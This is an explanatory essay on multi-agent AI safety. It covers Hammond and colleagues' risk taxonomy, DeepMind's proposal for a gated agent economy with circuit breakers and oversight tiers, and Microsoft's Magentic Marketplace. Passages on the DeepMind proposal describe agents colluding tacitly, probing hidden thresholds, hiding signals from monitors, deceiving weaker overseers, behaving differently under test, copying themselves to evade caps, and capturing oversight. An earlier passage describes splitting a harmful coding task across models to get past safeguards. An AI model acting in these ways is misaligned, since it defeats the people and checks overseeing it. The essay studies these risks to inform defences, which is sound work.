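# Making interactions among AI agents safe: market design, protocols and test environments

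## Why safe agents can still interact unsafely

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can send messages, place orders and move money. Most AI safety researchers study one agent at a time and check whether it does what its owner wants. Multi-agent safety is the study of what happens when agents interact, and it starts from the observation that a group of agents can do harm even if every member would pass that check. Some researchers in this field design markets for agents, protocols that specify which messages agents may exchange, and environments for testing these designs before money or lives depend on them.

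Two agents can each behave as they were trained to and still fail when they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment with two driving agents built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. The researchers trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, the American convention, and the other to pull over to the left, the Indian convention. Another model described simulated road scenes to both agents, and each chose a manoeuvre. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training. If the cars had different owners, each car would be obeying its owner's instructions, but neither would be acting for the patient in the ambulance, who would suffer from the delay.

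The experiment is small, and the researchers built the clash into the training, so 31 in 40 is not an estimate of how often real cars would block an ambulance. But the experiment does show that testing either driver alone, on its own country's roads, would probably have found nothing wrong.

### The terms

Most of the terms come from economics and computer science, and a deliberately low-stakes example from Hammond and colleagues can illustrate nearly all of them. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one in the evening and cancel the rest.

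The assistant is the agent, and the diner is its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. In a multi-principal system, the interacting agents act for different principals. One example is a system in which the assistants of a hundred diners interact with the booking agents of twenty restaurants. Fifty agents that a single firm runs for itself are not a multi-principal system, because they all act for the same principal.

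An equilibrium is a state in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behavior. Suppose a spare reservation is free and being able to choose late is worth two dollars to a diner. Each assistant then does best by booking as many tables as it can, regardless of what the other assistants do, so mass booking is the equilibrium. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and is not included in the action's price. If a late cancellation costs the restaurant thirty dollars, the assistant gains two dollars for its user and the restaurant loses thirty, while the reservation's price is zero.

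Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. A three-dollar cancellation fee would end mass booking without any change to the assistants. A thirty-dollar fee would also end it, while still allowing the rare spare booking that is worth more to the diner than it costs the restaurant. Economists call rules incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting the truth. Their standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the item is worth *v* to a bidder and the best rival bid is *b*, winning yields *v* − *b*, whatever the bidder's own bid was. The bidder therefore wants to win exactly when *v* is greater than *b*, and bidding *v* achieves this.

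A protocol is a shared specification of the messages agents may exchange and what each message commits them to. A booking protocol might contain a "hold" message that lapses after ten minutes and a "confirm" message that makes the sender liable for the fee. A testbed is a controlled environment where researchers can run populations of agents and measure how they behave. For instance, the same hundred assistants could book tables in a simulated town for a month under each of two different fees.

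### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, such as the two cars, neither of which benefits from a blocked road. They expect this problem to shrink as models get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate or doing so uses too many resources.

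"Conflict" here means any outcome in a mixed-motive setting (one where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash) when another outcome would leave one party better off and nobody worse off. The report's evidence includes GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models are long out of date, and the figure may well be too. But an agent that faithfully serves its own principal still has an incentive to take one more fish.

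Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. The likely explanation is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices jointly profitable without making an agreement or exchanging messages. The pricing agents have not malfunctioned, since they serve the stations well, but they do so at drivers' expense.

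Greater capability should therefore reduce miscoordination, but Hammond and colleagues warn that it may make conflict and collusion worse, because in both the agents' own objectives diverge from the outcome people want. This is the main argument for working on rules as well as on agents.

The report then lists seven risk factors, or mechanisms that lead to the failures. The remedies in the right-hand column below come mostly from Hammond and colleagues, but the grading of how far rules of interaction can address each factor is not theirs.

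| Risk factor | How it does harm | What rules of interaction could do |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One side knows something the other cannot check, so good bargains fail or deception pays | Much: reward truthful reports, let agents prove particular facts |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Much: lasting identities, reputation, limits on which commitments an agent may make |
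| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and enter feedback loops | Some: trading halts, limits on the speed of action |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine agents, or turn one agent against the rest | Some: secure protocols, limits on access |
| Network effects | Errors spread, and agents with the same underlying model fail together | Some: containment, though a market rule does not diversify the models |
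| Selection pressures | Competition favours agents with harmful dispositions | Indirect: change which conduct pays |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Little, until someone can measure it |

Theory is most encouraging about information. The revelation principle states, roughly, that any outcome a designer can reach with strategic participants can also be reached under rules that make telling the truth their best strategy. Computing those rules has often been impractical, though Hammond and colleagues suggest that more powerful agents might ease this constraint. But the proofs assume that participants have settled on their best strategy, and agents that are still learning may never settle. The report cites work by Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) on automated bidders in second-price auctions, whose rules should make honest bidding the best strategy.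 The bidders' adjustments to one another can become unstable, and their bids then fail to converge to the true values. A designer who has proved that a rule is incentive compatible therefore still needs to find out how learning agents behave under it.

A commitment device that lets an agent make binding promises will often let it make binding threats as well. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, whose victims pay more readily when the attacker can guarantee to restore their data.

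Destabilising dynamics have a precedent in finance. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading algorithms reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not start it. A temporary halt in trading was part of the response. A halt is a crude rule, but nobody needs to understand the agents to apply it.

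Some attacks fall outside such rules altogether. Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to get language models to write deliberately vulnerable code. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the hard but harmless parts of the job to a capable model with strict safeguards, and the rest to a weaker model without them, the rate rose to 43%. One person directed both models, and the models did not interact in a market, so the rules had no interaction to govern.

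A further objection to the whole approach is that the same rules can produce different results with different models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) put populations of three language models through the same repeated social dilemma, with later generations inheriting successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated around 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 populations started near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60%. Market designers therefore seem unable to treat participants as interchangeable, and need to retest a rule that works for one population of models on the next.

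Other researchers have quickly adopted the taxonomy. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a regularly updated catalogue of AI risks, lists multi-agent risks under the same three failures and seven factors, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses it to describe hazards that tests of single agents cannot predict. This adoption does not confirm that the taxonomy is correct. Hammond and colleagues themselves say that the factors overlap and may be incomplete, and they offer case studies for every factor except emergent agency. Practice also lags behind. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) include "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing agents, but describe work on multi-agent systems as ongoing research.

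### Older roots

Computer scientists studied versions of this problem long before language models. In 1980 Reid Smith published the contract net protocol, under which one machine in a network announces a task, other machines bid according to how well placed they are to do it, and the first machine awards the contract. Smith's machines worked on a common problem, so none had a reason to bid falsely. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler dropped that assumption in their 1988 papers on market-based ("agoric") systems, in which programs by different authors would trade processor time and storage at market prices. *Rules of Encounter* (1994), by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, treats the protocol as the thing to design and uses game theory to work out when an agent can gain by misreporting its tasks. In one example, delivery agents swap letters to shorten their rounds, and an agent may profit by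 hiding a letter or inventing one. This analysis requires specifying the agents' goals and how they choose, which nobody can do reliably for a language model. That is one reason researchers now rely so heavily on experiments.

### The funding call of 2026

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (11 June 2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, which covers such experiments. Google DeepMind's partners in the call are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder; the Cooperative AI Foundation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

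The agenda, which Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out in full, has four clusters:

- sandboxes and testbeds;
- the science of agent networks, i.e. how abilities, failures and volatility arise in populations of agents;
- agent infrastructure, which covers identity, reputation, commitment and the protocols that carry them;
- oversight and control of agents already in use, including mechanism design, circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents may act.

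Testbeds come first because the funders regard them as the bottleneck. Researchers can hardly evaluate or compare work in the other three clusters without realistic and reproducible environments. The funders want environments that hold a realistic number of agents and also reproduce the behaviour of the most capable models, but both demands draw on the same budget. One suggestion is to substitute smaller models for the large ones, though researchers would then have to prove that the smaller models behave like the large ones. The call also requires researchers to explain how far a testbed's results hold in real deployment, which is known as external validity.

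The funders made a debatable choice about infrastructure. They want researchers to stress-test and strengthen the protocols that companies already use, and they give low priority to replacements. A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so early designs tend to stay. This makes safety harder to add later, but it also means that a safer new protocol has little chance of displacing an established one. The drawback of the funders' choice is that researchers must work with designs whose developers, in the funders' view, tended to put utility before security.

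The call lists three papers as its inspiration, all from its own sponsors. Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" is about highly capable AI that arises from networks of less capable agents. The thesis of ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is about contracts that agents can enter without an intermediary. The third is the report by Hammond and colleagues. In that sense, the agenda reflects the sponsors' own view of the problem, although they also invite proposals outside the listed topics.

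The Cooperative AI Foundation's call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* funds projects lasting one to two years, with up to $300,000 each or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. The total funding would pay for about 33 projects at the lower maximum or 10 at the higher one. Companies may join a project but not lead it, and reviewers consider whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway. Applications closed on 8 August 2026. The funders promised decisions in autumn, and the call's page listed no awards in early September.

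### The ten cases

The ten cases below concern the conditions under which agents of different principals meet. They exclude work on making a single agent better behaved. Six cases deal with market rules: Google DeepMind's proposal for a gated agent economy, the test market Magentic Marketplace, the real market Project Deal, and studies of pricing, dishonest sellers and auctions for work. Two deal with protocols, one with the Agent2Agent and Agent Payments protocols and the other with the enforceable agreements of Scaling Trust. The last two are test environments: the Concordia contest, in which agents had to cooperate with strangers, and experiments in which groups of agents shared a workspace.

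## Google DeepMind's proposal for a gated agent economy

Two Google DeepMind papers from late 2025 propose that AI agents should trade in markets with guarded borders. "Virtual Agent Economies" (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the kinds of agent economy that could arise and the choices open to their designers. "Distributional AGI Safety", which Tomašev and several of the same co-authors published three months later, considers the possibility that a network of agents might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single agent does. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In response, the paper proposes a market for agents with four layers of defence. Neither paper reports an experiment, so the case for the proposal depends on its arguments and on evidence from elsewhere.

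### Emergent or intentional, permeable or sealed

Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, more or less separated from the human economy. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An emergent economy grows unplanned as people adopt agents, while an intentional one is built for a purpose, such as safe experiments. Permeability is how freely money, data and actions pass between the sandbox and the outside.

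One scenario in the proposal shows how trade between agents might begin. Two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. The assistant whose user minds less gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The assistant that gave way can later spend this money on a request that matters more to its user. A bad bargain would lose only tokens in a sealed market, but could leave someone without a holiday in a permeable one.

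The researchers expect an emergent and highly permeable economy by default, meaning that agents take part in the existing one. They worry most about contagion. The trading programs involved in the 2010 flash crash were far simpler than today's agents, and a similar crash among agents could reach households through every account the agents can use. A separate currency for agents would provide some insulation, because a regulator could supervise its exchange for ordinary money. The degree of protection would depend on the terms of exchange. For example, a limit of $100 per user per day would slow a run on the exchange but also limit what an agent could buy outside the agent economy with its earnings.

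No single actor sets the permeability of an economy. If one bank refuses payments from agents and its competitors accept them, customers who use agents can switch banks. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this as a collective action problem. It is a serious one for their proposal because whoever builds a gated market has to persuade people not to trade outside it.

It is less clear that an agent economy would emerge unaided. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments with GPT and DeepSeek models, including 24 independent worlds of six agents each. When the agents had balances, a way to transfer money and a say in governance, but nothing to produce, they talked and managed public provision but made no substantive transfers to one another. This suggests that trade depends on the tasks people give agents, and that a payment channel is not enough to start it. The result does not contradict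 the forecast, because agents in real use have work to sell.

A permeable economy could also widen inequality. Early studies cited by Tomašev and colleagues found that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and agents may negotiate thousands of times more often than people. As a remedy, they discuss giving every user the same budget of agent currency to spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. They concede that this would not fully equalise results, because a better agent would bid more skilfully with the same budget.

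### The patchwork hypothesis

"Distributional AGI Safety" describes a route to AGI called patchwork AGI, in which agents that are not generally intelligent do together what a general intelligence could do. Suppose a bank asks an agent to assess a takeover. The agent hires a specialist to read the target's accounts, another to model its cash flow, and a third with paid access to a legal database. The group might complete work that no member could do alone. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release, but no developer would have built or tested this group, and it might exist for only an afternoon.

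The argument has four main premises:

- Single agents remain uneven, and each lacks some skill, tool or permission that general work requires.
- Agents can split up a task and send each part to whichever agent does it best.
- Specialists are cheap enough that buyers hire them instead of using one frontier model for everything.
- Shared protocols let agents from different makers find and hire one another.

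Single models have improved enough since December 2025 to weaken the first premise. The paper put most models' task horizon below three hours. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the research organisation METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tests cannot reliably measure anything longer. A model that can do two days' work alone needs other agents less. But it still fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so a buyer has reason to pay a second agent to check the result. Greater skill also does not give an agent access to a database it has no licence for. The premise about price still largely holds, because a buyer with a simple task does not need to pay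 for the best model.

The position paper *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) makes a theoretical case for the hypothesis. It starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learner does best on every conceivable task, and compares single learners with systems that route tasks to specialised agents. The theorem is a weak foundation because it averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. It leaves open whether one model can learn the tasks people care about.

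Google DeepMind's researchers have not settled on a single route either. In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of agents as one of four paths from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new AI paradigms and recursive improvement. There, collectives matter after AGI exists, whereas in the patchwork hypothesis they produce AGI.

The idea is older than today's language models. Eric Drexler, co-author of the 1988 papers on agoric systems, proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). It treats general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services, including services that develop new ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a simple version in which one service supplies a model of the world, another plans and a third decides. Each has limited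 resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent. Drexler's model is partly a recommendation, because he considers task-focused components safer than one powerful agent. The DeepMind team starts from a similar picture but sees a hazard that needs rules, although it too thinks a network may prove easier to govern than a single agent.

Drexler revisited the model about four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise and write code. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a single general system would be too complex. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still saw developers adapting general models to narrow roles, which made the models cheaper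 and more reliable.

The most likely patchwork may therefore consist of many copies of a few general models in different roles. The essay *AGIs as collectives* describes a similar group, whose members may start out identical, can each play several roles, and might each pursue large-scale goals. Such a collective would undermine a safety argument that depends on every member being narrow. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), by contrast, would count even an "archipelago" of isolated specialists as general intelligence. For safety, whether a group counts as general intelligence matters less than how its members are connected, because isolated specialists cannot combine their abilities to do something that none of them can do alone.

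The DeepMind team proposes several signs that a network is becoming generally capable. Overseers would look for sudden jumps in the network's ability to solve problems, especially if its agents are also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. They would also graph which agents interact and look for a cluster that is becoming an "intelligence core". A cluster of 12 agents that had begun to pass most difficult tasks among themselves while buying up computing power would be a candidate, but a successful logistics firm would be one too. The team admits that methods developed for human social networks need extending, because agents can disappear, return, copy themselves and act through proxies. Investigators could use the proposed signs to decide where to look, but nobody has shown that the signs distinguish a dangerous collective from a productive one.

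### The gate

Market design, the first of the four layers, is the core of the proposal. The later paper recommends a sandbox in which designers define, monitor and control every channel in or out. A fully sealed sandbox would protect strongly against escape or outside manipulation, but Tomašev and colleagues call it useless as an economy.

In a sandbox where agents plan a retailer's purchases, the gate might let in stock levels and let out only orders in a fixed format, to listed suppliers, for at most $5,000. An agent could not send out a program, but a hundred agents could still place valid orders for the same medicine and cause a shortage. An agent might also encode a message in the quantities it orders. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the market is valuable because it affects the world, and that any channel through which it does so can also leak. They suggest starting with narrow,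 controllable uses and comparing several designs. This is sensible, but success with few channels may not carry over to many, because channels that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten channels to 4,950 with a hundred.

People could approve the most consequential actions, but the team expects agents to act too often for this to be feasible. Suppose 10,000 agents each make one consequential request an hour and a reviewer needs three minutes per request. The market would need 500 reviewers on duty at all times. If an automated filter sent only 1% of requests to people, five reviewers would be enough, but the filter would decide the other 99%. If ten harmful requests an hour reached the filter and it wrongly cleared one in ten, one harmful request would go through every hour without human review.

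Tomašev and colleagues accept this dependence and propose three tiers of oversight. Automated overseers enforce basic rules and flag anomalies, automated adjudicators can temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts handle novel, complex or high-stakes cases. The design uses people's attention well, but its weakness is the first tier, since experts can judge only what the overseers flag. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI*, which builds on the DeepMind proposal, that more capable agents can learn to deceive less capable models. The DeepMind team says that using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI needs more research.

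### Fees for harm to others

Even a perfect gate would not stop agents from harming one another inside the market. The DeepMind team would therefore charge agents for externalities through a Pigouvian tax.

The paper's main example is a shared database that agents search before they answer questions. An agent that fills the database with summaries of existing entries makes searches slower and less accurate for the others. The proposed fee rises the more closely a new entry resembles existing, verified ones, so an entry that is 95% redundant would be expensive to add, while new and verifiable information would cost little.

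The paper gives no prices, so the following schedule is invented purely as an illustration. Suppose an exact duplicate costs other users $2 over its lifetime, and let *s* be the overlap with existing entries, from 0 to 1. Every entry pays a handling charge of one cent. Above an overlap of one half, it also pays

2 × ((*s* − 0.5) / 0.5)² dollars.

| Overlap | Fee | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.01 | A new measurement |
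| 70% | $0.33 | A known finding with some new figures |
| 95% | $1.63 | An unverified summary of an existing entry |
| 100% | $2.01 | An exact copy |

Suppose an agent gains five cents from each summary it posts, perhaps because the summaries advertise its services. Without a fee, 1,000 summaries with 95% overlap earn it $50 and cost the other users $1,620. With the fee, the agent would pay $1,630 to post them, so it stops. An agent with a new measurement worth 40 cents would pay one cent, so it still posts the measurement.

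The result depends on how overlap is measured. If the first agent can reword its summaries until the score falls to 50%, its fee drops from $1.63 to one cent and the database becomes just as cluttered. The fee can also deter useful work, such as a second laboratory's independent confirmation of a result. That entry may have 95% overlap with the first, but it is valuable because the two agree. The DeepMind team notes that redundancy is sometimes desirable and says that wider use would require estimators of information's value for each kind of problem. An accurate estimator would be much harder to build than a similarity score.

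The team also considers a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on economist James Tobin's proposed tax on financial transactions. Agents can send messages almost for free, so they may bargain by making huge numbers of offers or flood a service with requests. At a tenth of a cent per message, an ordinary negotiation of 30 messages would cost three cents, while making 100,000 offers to win a discount would cost $100. The team acknowledges that such taxes have risks and downsides. One is that the tax would also fall on useful messages, such as a check of a seller's safety certificate. A firm could also avoid the tax by merging ten specialist agents into one, whose internal steps would not count as messages. Overseers would then lose the record of interactions on which much of the proposal depends.

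Safety checks cost money too, which creates a risk of adverse selection, where careless agents undercut safer ones and drive them out of the market. Suppose a careful agent charges $1.10 for a job, and a careless one charges $1.00 but causes 30 cents of harm on average. The DeepMind team proposes safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. That could work when the harm falls on the buyer, who would avoid 30 cents of harm by paying 10 cents more. If the harm falls on strangers, the buyer has no financial reason to choose the careful agent, so the market also needs a 30-cent fee on the careless one or a ban on uncertified agents. Setting the fee requires knowing the harm in advance, which the team admits is often impossible for complex tasks.

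### Circuit breakers and capability caps

Fees work gradually and might be too slow to stop a cascade among agents. The proposed circuit breakers would act automatically on warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, a group of agents monopolising a resource, or a burst of newly created tools. A breaker might first raise transaction costs or limit requests for particular agents or a part of the market. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity until investigators had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

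An agent that profits from rapid trading has an incentive to stay just below any limit that would stop it, for example by making 999 transactions a minute if the breaker trips at 1,000. The team foresees this and proposes hidden thresholds that change over time, much as financial auditors keep some of their checks secret. Changing the thresholds is as important as hiding them, because an agent that loses little by testing a fixed limit can find it among 1,000 possible values in about ten trials, halving the remaining range each time.

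Secrecy also conflicts with another proposal for agent economies. *AgentCity* (2026) would require rules that are readable, deterministic and open to public audit, and says an economy of agents with different principals cannot be governed without them. A compromise would be to publish the rules and penalties but hide the exact trigger values. Honest traders could still face halts they could not have foreseen, and an appeals process would have to explain the decision without revealing the trigger.

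The capability caps are meant to prevent a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in the collective's abilities:

- Permanent barriers would divide the market into sub-markets. An agent that runs code could not call an agent that reads sensitive data directly, and would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway.
- Dynamic limits would quarantine agents or ration their resources if they acquired too much computing power, created new agents too quickly or suddenly improved on test tasks.
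- Emergency powers would let overseers disable dangerous tools, such as those for self-modification, or slow the whole market down.

A cap on each agent fails if agents can copy themselves. Under a limit of 5% of the market's computing power, an agent that held 4% could make four copies, and the five would together hold 20%. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, shows in a simulation that copying an agent's skill can have different economic meanings. Market rules might treat the copy as a new independent supplier, treat it as extra capacity under licence, or split the original's position among successors that inherit only some of its obligations. The DeepMind proposal deals with the simplest evasion by tying every agent, and any agent it helps to create, to a verified human or corporate owner, and by limiting the power of owners and groups as well as single agents. But the patchwork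 hypothesis is about groups of agents with different owners, and overseers would have to recognise such a group from the uncertain signs described above before they could cap it.

The DeepMind team sees a compensating advantage in a network of agents, because regulators can observe and slow transactions between them, whereas the reasoning inside a single AGI may be opaque. This is the best argument for the proposal, but it assumes that transaction records are informative. Pierucci and colleagues point out that agents could hide signals in prices, timing or product descriptions. *AI Agent Economics* adds that a short command to a tool can redistribute resources or shut an agent out of production without using any economic language. Overseers therefore need to audit changes in money and access as well as agents' messages to one another.

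### Requirements for agents and their overseers

The second layer, baseline agent safety, sets conditions for entering the market. An agent would need certified resistance to attacks, a reliable way for authorised people to stop it, and its own local sandbox. It would also have to be individually aligned, keep a record of its decisions that auditors can follow, and withstand malicious instructions from other agents. Stopping an agent is harder in a market than in isolation because it may have delegated work to agents elsewhere. The system would also have to trace and stop those tasks, and be able to restart them safely after a false alarm.

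These conditions make the market rules depend on the single-agent safety research they are supposed to supplement. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour, so a certificate may describe only how an agent behaves during certification. The DeepMind team proposes periodic retesting, which helps with new attacks but does little about an agent that recognises every test. The team also concedes that strict containment may be unachievable for an individual agent and that methods for reading a model's internal workings cannot yet replace tests of its behaviour.

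The third layer is monitoring. Besides the search for emerging general intelligence, it includes indicators of systemic risk, independent human overseers with the power to intervene, continuous test attacks on whole groups of agents, and tools for reconstructing incidents. Market-wide logs would record prompts and tool calls as well as results, and would also feed a reputation system. Agents that take on risky tasks would deposit a stake, which they would forfeit for malicious or negligent conduct.

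Reputation can make collusion easier. The DeepMind market needs persistent identities and long records to reward honesty, but these also let two sellers recognise each other and reward past refusals to undercut. In an older model, Drexler argued that designers can readily prevent collusion among highly capable question-answering systems by giving them different knowledge and roles, having some criticise others' proposals, and removing their memory of earlier rounds. The DeepMind team would look for collusion in the transaction network, for instance in circular trades or in prices that supposedly independent agents move together. Tacit collusion is harder to detect this way, since sellers with the same costs may charge similar prices without colluding.

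### Regulation and capture

The fourth layer lies outside the market's code. In both papers the researchers would borrow from company law, which can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee caused the harm. The law could likewise treat an agent collective as a single accountable entity. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because a collective may lack the registration, assets and directors that a company has before anything goes wrong, and it may dissolve as soon as its task is done.

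Insurers could help by refusing to cover agents with poor safeguards or charging more for riskier roles. The proposal also includes common safety standards, taxes or other limits on excessive concentrations of computing power, and international agreements to prevent havens for dangerous agents. Insurers would need data on past losses, and little exists for agent collectives. International agreements would face the same collective action problem as the sandbox, because a country that hosted an ungated market could attract the business.

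A central authority that can revoke identities, freeze deposits and halt trading would be an obvious target. The DeepMind team warns that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them against others. They propose having several independent overseers and call for technical and institutional ways to keep those overseers accountable, though this call largely restates the problem.

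*AgentCity* goes further by separating powers. Human principals write a founding set of rules that agents cannot change, and a tamper-evident ledger records every economically significant action. These measures would make it harder for agents to take over and easier for outsiders to detect abuse, but they provide less protection against the people who write the rules. Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph" that specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions incur penalties, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Auditors could use the graph to see where authority is concentrated, but somebody still has to be able to amend it.

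### What exists so far

The DeepMind team says that many of its measures still need development. Some components already exist separately. Stock exchanges use trading halts, developers have protocols that let agents communicate and use tools, and there are standards for digital identities and signed credentials. The CaMeL system controls where data may flow, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction still cannot send protected information to an unauthorized destination. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a deliberately created, closed market for experiments, and a companion paper to *Institutional AI* applies governance graphs to simulated pricing agents. None of these combines the four layers in a working economy, and the fee on redundant data, the capability caps and the detection of emerging AGI exist only as designs.

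Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with pilots under regulatory supervision, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. A campus pilot could compare two fees on the same buildings and record how often agents trip a breaker, evade a limit or interrupt a human reviewer. With a few hundred agents and one operator, designers could learn much about the fees and breakers, but little about capture or whether rival firms would agree to trade in the gated economy.

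## Magentic Marketplace, a test market for buying and selling agents

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, open-source software that simulates a market with one operator. Up to 100 agents shop on behalf of customers while 300 others sell on behalf of businesses. The customers, goods and money are all imaginary, so researchers can change a market rule, rerun the simulation with the same customers and measure what those customers gain or lose.

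### From request to payment

An assistant agent represents a customer, and a service agent represents a business. They communicate through a central server, which also keeps the catalogue of businesses and handles the simulated payments.

The server has three endpoints, which are addresses where agents send requests. "Register" adds an agent to the market and gives it an identifying token. "Protocol" lists the actions currently available and the format each one requires. "Action" carries out one of them. The five actions are search, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment, and receive messages. Because agents look up the actions while they run, researchers can add new ones, such as refunds or reviews, without rewriting the agents. The server uses the web's HTTP standard, as do commercial protocols such as Agent2Agent.

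One sample customer in *Magentic Marketplace*, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate, listed at $10.99, from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her order might go like this:

1. Her assistant searches for restaurants that serve flautas, and the server returns names and short descriptions.
2. The assistant texts several restaurants to ask about the dish, the seating and the music.
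3. Each restaurant's service agent checks its own records and replies. If it can help, it also sends an order proposal with items, quantities and prices.
4. The assistant uses "receive" to collect the replies that have arrived so far.
5. It pays by naming the proposal it accepts, and the server records the transaction.

Only assistants can search and pay, and only service agents can make proposals. No rule sets how many restaurants an assistant must ask or how long it must wait, so it may pay as soon as the first proposal arrives.

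### Scoring a purchase

Microsoft's team scores each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every requested item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. Value is the dollar amount a fully met request is worth to the customer. The researchers set it at twice the average price of the requested items.

If $10.99 is the average price of Alice's dish, her value is $21.98. A correct order at that price gives her 21.98 × 1 − 10.99 = $10.99 of utility. If the restaurant has no live music, the same order gives her 21.98 × 0 − 10.99 = −$10.99, which is worse than the zero utility she gets from buying nothing.

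This formula penalizes a missing amenity much more than a high price. Suppose another restaurant charges $8.99, but the assistant has not asked whether it has live music. The cheaper restaurant is the better choice only if the chance of live music is above about 91%. A good assistant would therefore ask, especially since asking carries no penalty in this market.

Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. It leaves out sellers' profits and the customer's time. It also treats dinner without music as worthless, which probably exaggerates the harm from small mistakes.

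### Buying with good and bad search

The researchers generated customers and businesses for two trades, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items or services and one or two amenities. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran every experiment five times. They tested proprietary models from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and open models from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20b) and Alibaba (two sizes of Qwen3).

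In the perfect search condition, each assistant started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. In the more realistic condition, the assistant wrote its own search query and paged through results ten at a time. The researchers compared both with three simple rules for choosing among businesses that offered the right items: choosing at random, choosing the cheapest without knowing the amenities, and choosing at random among those that also had the right amenities. The optimum was the cheapest business that met the whole request.

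With ordinary search, the proprietary models beat the first two rules but not the third. Beating the second, the cheapest-price rule, is more informative because that rule has a complete price list but no information about amenities. To beat it, the assistants had to find out about amenities, which they could do by asking. Conversation was therefore worth more to customers than a complete price list but less than a reliable list of amenities, which a platform could publish.

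The best models came close to the optimum with perfect search. The paper singles out GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft's blog post on *Magentic Marketplace* names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and both Claude models. GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search, so a small open model can be a competent buyer. The larger Qwen3 model was not a competent buyer, as it sometimes stopped before paying, bought repeatedly without comparing, or criticised its own mistake while making it.

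### More results, worse purchases

When Microsoft's team raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, agents did worse, even though they can read a hundred listings in the time a person needs for a few. In the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model could do.

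The blog post gives approximate levels of welfare in dollars, for an optimum of about 2,200:

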